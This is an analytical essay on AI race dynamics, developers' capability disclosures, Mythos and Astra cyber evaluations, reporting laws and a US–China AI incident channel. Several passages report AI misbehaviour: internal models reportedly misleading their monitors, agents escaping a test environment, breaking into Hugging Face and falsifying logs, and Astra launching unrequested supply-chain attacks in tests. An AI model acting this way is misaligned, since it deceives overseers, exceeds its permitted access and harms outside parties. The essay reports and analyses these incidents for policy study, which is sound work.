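The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was only just statistically significant, and was no longer so when the researchers left out participants' first-round behaviour. After a participant's own unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these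 analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

The experiment also cannot show whether openness slows a race, because every participant could see the other player's position and previous choice. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the formal models a disaster hurts everyone. The result does suggest that the content of a disclosure matters, since a company that reveals it has cut corners may encourage its competitors to do the same, even if they learn nothing new about who is ahead.

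### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with internal measurements of the company's models since GPT-3.5. AI developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki conceded that publishing them gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

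The figures measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training, and lower figures mean better predictions. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.04.

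OpenAI tested its models on code from its own internal codebase. The last column of this table converts each figure into a typical probability (a geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
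| The range where Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which level. He expected more surprises in the next range and thought that AI could produce an avalanche of advances in training methods as early as 2027. He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for crossing a limit was a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He did not specify the first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports.

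Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, soon responded that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in his newsletter, thezvi. Microsoft used the test set with OpenAI's permission. The scores are directly comparable because both companies' models were tested on the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way.

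Other developers cannot make that comparison as easily. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities add up to 200 for each. If one model divides the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other divides it into 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0, which looks worse. Suleyman suggested dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. Developers would still need a common test set, and a model trained on similar material would have an advantage on it.

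A more serious objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledged that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly improves it without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A company could therefore stay within an agreed perplexity limit and still pull ahead by other means. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

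The graph may also be misleading. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact of the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

### A signal, a bid or an advertisement

The figures are not a costly signal of capability, because OpenAI could have published false ones just as easily. Outsiders would need both its internal models and its private test set to check them. OpenAI did give up an advantage by publishing, but only because its figures were presumably true. A company that made up its results would have had no secret to give away, and the same is true of a government that claims to declassify a weapon it doesn't have.

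The post could still be a costly signal that OpenAI sincerely wants limits. Suppose a developer loses 2 by publishing, because it helps competitors, but publishing raises the chance of an agreement by 0.2. A developer that values an agreement at 15 gains 0.2 × 15 − 2 = 1 by publishing. One that would rather keep racing values an agreement at 0, so it would lose 2 and keeps quiet. But if the published figures also impress investors and recruits, and that is worth 3, the second developer gains 1 and publishes too, so outsiders cannot tell from the post which kind of developer OpenAI is.

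OpenAI had progress to advertise. According to Mowshowitz, the graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and another in the next internal model. Microsoft's 0.819, the only directly comparable figure from another company, is worse than OpenAI's 0.76. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The post appeared two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the timing may be a coincidence.

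Even so, the post's contents are best explained as a bid for common limits. An advertisement would not need to list the measure's weaknesses or propose something that could hold back OpenAI itself. If OpenAI is in the lead, it would reach any common limit first and have to wait for its competitors to catch up, as the leader does under the pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe. But the bid is weak because the post commits OpenAI to nothing. It would be much more credible if OpenAI named a limit and let outsiders check that it had stopped there.

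Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own figures. Anthropic may have had legal reasons to stay silent, although under the unravelling argument silence suggests that a company has something to hide. It had just sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz points out that American securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December. Publishing a figure might also have exposed it to legal claims for leaving that figure out of its prospectus. He adds that Anthropic stated in the prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier did not describe the company's own development or release timelines.

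The post's effect on the race is unknown. Microsoft's reply shows that one disclosure can prompt another, but not that either company slowed down. Competitors that learned they were close to OpenAI might take fewer precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. To make pacing easier, OpenAI would have to keep publishing current figures for its internal models, so competitors could quickly notice if it sped up.

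### Models kept inside the company

Later in November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. The report cited more than two dozen sources and did not name the employees. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn ...* (2026), the sources said the companies were struggling to control systems more powerful than those available to the public. Some internal models had reportedly concealed how they reached their answers, or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

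Outsiders cannot judge how well placed these sources were, or whether they were describing the same models. An employee who wants to stop a project has reason to emphasise its dangers, and talk of a model too powerful to release can make a company look more advanced. The evidence that internal models are ahead of released ones is stronger than the evidence that this gap is as dangerous as the sources said. OpenAI itself has published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. But neither those manuscripts nor the press reports establish how many months ahead the internal models are, which is the quantity that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

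An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI had already acknowledged that two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident conflicts with a simplifying assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's extension, that a capability creates danger only after deployment.

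Delaying a release for safety can also make pacing harder to sustain. If a company keeps developing at the same speed but holds its models back for a year instead of six months, its competitors have to wait longer to see what it can do. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.15, pacing is sustainable with a six-month lag but not with a one-year lag. The company could avoid this problem by reporting its internal progress without releasing the models.

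## What AI developers tell governments, and how governments respond

A company can report on its internal models to a government without telling its competitors, but it usually wants something from that government. It has reason to make its models sound powerful if it hopes for a defence contract, help with data centres, or rules that smaller companies would struggle to meet, and reason to make them sound ordinary if it fears a ban or a lawsuit. A company may have both motives, and an official with no access to the models cannot easily tell whether it is overstating or understating what they can do.

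The official could correct for the bias if it always went the same way. If every developer added 20 points to its model's true level on a scale from 0 to 100, an official who heard 60 would know the true level was 40. If half the developers added 20 and the other half subtracted 20, a report of 60 could mean 40 or 80, and an official who accepted the figure would be wrong by 20 points either way.

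A developer can understate a capability without lying by testing a model briefly, with little computing power, and reporting that it saw nothing alarming. It can exaggerate by publishing the model's best result and leaving out the failures. Officials therefore need to know how the developer ran its tests as well as how the model scored.

A developer's warning that its model is dangerous is especially hard to interpret because it also advertises how capable the model is. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is consistent with the critics' view but doesn't prove it, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never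 comes.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was also both a warning and an advertisement. Much of the evidence came from comparisons with earlier models. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when they repeated the experiment. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of a program ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

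They also claimed that the model made such attacks cheap and easy. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw and had a working attack the next morning. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

Some details count against the idea that Anthropic was simply exaggerating. Carlini and colleagues wrote that one of the model's best-known finds, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, was not critical and would be hard to exploit. They also admitted the model had failed to build a working attack from the flaw in the virtual machine monitor. But a company can benefit from a few such admissions if they make its larger claims easier to believe.

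Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic inferred that, if this pattern held, the model's remaining finds included over a thousand more critical flaws. But the sample was small, and it may not represent the rest because Anthropic gives priority to finds that look severe.

Anthropic called its limited release Project Glasswing. The company wanted its partners, who included open-source developers, to secure important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, but worried that attackers might have the advantage at first.

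Holding a model back is a weak signal that it is powerful. Suppose a developer would earn 10 by releasing a strong model and 2 by releasing a mediocre one. A developer with a mediocre model gives up less by withholding it, so it can easily send the same signal. Reports from people who have used the model are better evidence. Anthropic said at the launch that it had been discussing its model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. It also gave early access to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute's job was to establish whether the model was a real step change, not to assess Anthropic's motives.

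Some security specialists stayed sceptical. In *Mythos or mirage*, published by Airbus's cybersecurity business, Jowers (2026) urged companies to look past the marketing to the practical burdens such a model would bring. The publisher sells security services, so it has an interest in how customers see a competing tool, but the advice applies even if the model is strong.

### What the British institute found

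The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any expert-level challenge before April 2025.

The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, has a 32-step attack that goes from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this attack would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a network that controls industrial equipment.

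In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | – |
| Attempts that completed Cooling Tower | – | 0 | 3 of 10 |

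Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The increase from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18 per cent of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

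The institute warned in April that the model's failure on Cooling Tower did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later a newer version completed the range. Failure on such a test doesn't rule out success with a later version, a better prompt or a larger budget, although success does prove that a model can do something under the test's conditions.

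The results depended heavily on the testing budget. Each attempt on the ranges could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed Drew Breunig's observation that the institute got better results the more money it spent. Governments asking what a model can do should therefore also ask how much the tester spent.

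The institute noted that its ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

| Anthropic's claim | What the institute's tests add |
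|---|---|
| The model is much better at attacks than its predecessors | Support, from the comparison with Opus 4.6 |
| It can carry out attacks without human help | Support, on simulated networks without defenders |
| It found serious unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | No direct evidence, because the institute used its own challenges |
| People without security training can use it to build attacks | No direct evidence |
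| Defenders need a head start before such models spread | Partial support, because the institute also expects more such models |

Willison thought the results backed up Anthropic's claims about the model's skill at finding security flaws. Tom Quinn, writing about the same results for the news site DIGIT, thought it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat that Anthropic had described. The results support both views, because Willison was writing about skill and Quinn about the danger to real organisations, which also depends on their defences.

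Claims about the model grew stronger as they spread, and went beyond what the institute's tests had shown. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that people across industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and hospitals.

But the institute also had to raise its own forecasts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate they would nearly triple in a year, and at the second they would grow nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than even the faster trend, though the institute did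 not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. GPT-5.5's result supports Anthropic's warning that other developers would soon have similar models.

### The American response

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. Voluntary agreements like these give officials better evidence than a company's word, but only about the models the company submits. Officials can't learn from this testing whether the company has a stronger internal model it hasn't disclosed.

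President Trump's administration at first showed little interest in the dangers of AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue talks with China on AI and had found its attitude much more laissez-faire. He said its attitude had changed in the few weeks before the interview. Officials told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos had prompted discussions about an emergency channel with Beijing.

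The American government took more formal measures in June. It issued an order on early access to AI models on 2 June, and that month it also restricted foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction has since ended.

Anthropic's April announcement plausibly had some influence on the June measures, because the Los Angeles Times published its account of officials' alarm three weeks before the order. But the sequence does not prove that the announcement caused the measures, since by June officials could also consult the British results and see that OpenAI had a comparable model.

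It is much less clear that Anthropic got the policy it wanted. It had called for coordinated defence across the software industry, and early government access to models could help with that. Restricting foreign access fits that aim poorly, because people in many countries maintain the software that needs fixing. OpenBSD, for example, is based in Canada. Foreign maintainers without access to the best model have to search for flaws with a weaker one. A government that believes a model is a powerful weapon may still withhold it from foreigners, including friendly ones.

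A developer may keep quiet if it expects that a warning could lead the government to restrict it. Suppose it thinks that a believed warning has a 0.7 chance of bringing help worth 6 to it and a 0.3 chance of bringing a restriction worth −10 to it. It expects to gain 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2, so it gives the warning. If the chance of a restriction rises to 0.4 and the chance of help falls to 0.6, it expects to lose 0.4 and says nothing. A government that wants early warnings therefore has to consider how it treats the developers that give them. But if warnings brought only benefits, developers would have good reason to invent them.

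### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI judges its models against danger levels defined in advance in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development.

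On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

A published definition makes the claim clearer than a general statement that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI cannot easily move the threshold unnoticed. But OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed it, and a company may apply the label as a precaution. If it did so whenever it saw at least a 10 per cent chance that a model could carry out the attacks in the definition, outsiders would learn from the label only that the company put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

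*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the victims get from someone else. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its simulated targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

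This is independent evidence that Astra can complete a complicated attack. It is weaker evidence of how often Astra would succeed if directed to attack, because the remaining 70.8 per cent of runs may include some in which it could have attacked but did not. A simulation also cannot confirm that Astra meets the Critical level, which requires the ability to defeat many hardened systems in the real world. To confirm that, outside testers would need to try Astra on such systems with the owners' permission, and OpenAI would have to let them use the version without safeguards.

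### Duties to report

Mythos and Astra became subjects of public debate because their developers chose to talk about them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to disclose some of this information.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
| Start of the duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
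| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

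Large developers must also report on models they use only internally, by sending the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on the incidents that companies disclose, without identifying the companies. A government can therefore learn about an internal model without competitors or foreign governments finding out, unless somebody leaks the summary.

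New York's law, as amended in 2026, follows California's closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The European rules centre on models that companies put on the market, so they mostly do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even if it is the company's most capable. A developer may have to notify the Commission before a model reaches the market, because notice is due within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 training operations. Officials learn from this notice that a large model is coming, but little about its abilities.

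These laws do more to discourage silence than exaggeration. Under a reporting duty, an official can treat silence as a possible violation and ask about it. But the summaries are still the developer's own account, and a company that has tested its model lightly will have little to summarise. California's emergency office has no power to demand the model and test it, whereas the European Commission can do so if a company's documents are not enough.

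California also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This attaches a legal penalty to what would otherwise be cheap talk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes. Being caught lying would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

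### How Chinese officials read American warnings

American warnings also reach Beijing, and Chinese officials have had reason to distrust them. The Los Angeles Times reports that the two governments first discussed AI dangers at a high level in California in 2023 and held formal talks in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended the Swiss talks told it that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

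Sullivan said the Chinese saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion is understandable, since an American government that wanted to freeze its lead would propose the same limits as one that feared AI. Chinese officials would have had better evidence of American motives if the limits had clearly hurt American companies at least as much as Chinese ones.

Despite this suspicion, the two governments agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In an agreement of that kind, both sides commit to the same restraint, and neither has to accept the other's estimate of how capable AI is.

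Mythos appears to have influenced Beijing more than the arguments of 2024 did. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos alarmed both Washington and Beijing, although the officials it quotes are American. This fits the idea that demonstrations are more convincing than words, since by May 2026 Chinese officials could read the British test results and see developers patching real flaws. But Beijing had other reasons to talk, including a presidential summit and a long tariff negotiation.

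American behaviour since then has given Chinese officials evidence for either view. The United States still restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and its June measures briefly kept foreigners from two advanced models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen in November, called the technology "almost completely good". A Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder how seriously the American government takes the dangers its companies describe. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that cooperation is also harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

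### The US–China channel

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 as part of trade negotiations in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported it on 24 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

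The White House and the Chinese State Council gave slightly different accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that the next meeting would take place by November, while the State Council referred to AI and said that the meeting would be in November. More importantly, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify an alert, or what information each side would share.

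The idea has a nuclear precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both had an interest in being believed, because an accident that looked like an attack could have started a war.

An early AI alert could be credible for a similar reason. Suppose a government deliberately launches a cyber attack on a rival's power grid and expects to escape blame. Sending an alert detailed enough for the rival to stop the attack might eliminate most of the government's gain, so it would not send one. A government whose AI agent had escaped by accident would lose nothing by helping the rival stop it. A prompt and useful alert is therefore a credible signal that the incident was an accident. Once the rival has discovered and stopped the attack, a deliberate attacker would also lose nothing by claiming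 an accident.

Governments can send early alerts only if they learn of incidents early. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems for reporting serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. California's 15-day deadline would be much too slow. Even developers may find out late. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July says the company established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. VOA adds that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

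Triolo thinks one likely trigger for an alert is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the threshold is too low, the two governments might exchange so many alerts that officials stop reading them carefully. But a high threshold could let an agent spend days inside a rival's networks before anyone had to alert the rival.

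An alert also reveals a capability. If a government reports that one of its country's internal models has broken into a power company, its rival learns what the model can do and perhaps which flaw it used. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government might therefore delay an alert until it was sure the rival would find out anyway, when the alert would be least useful.

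A call to a rival also helps only if the rival answers. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and let the countries compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could help reduce disbelief by making each side's results easier for the other to interpret, but they would not show whether the other side had tested its best model. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not said who would staff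 the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Military planners on either side have little reason to change their plans because of an understanding that only one side describes and nobody can check.

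Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article of 24 November 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that China and the United States next use their AI talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That could make a warning from a company such as Anthropic more informative abroad, because foreign officials would know which tests it was based on.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported in late November that both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for the 27th. By early December neither government appears to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether they met as planned or what they decided. There is no public sign that either government has used the incident channel, though both might prefer to keep an alert secret. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على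 تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).
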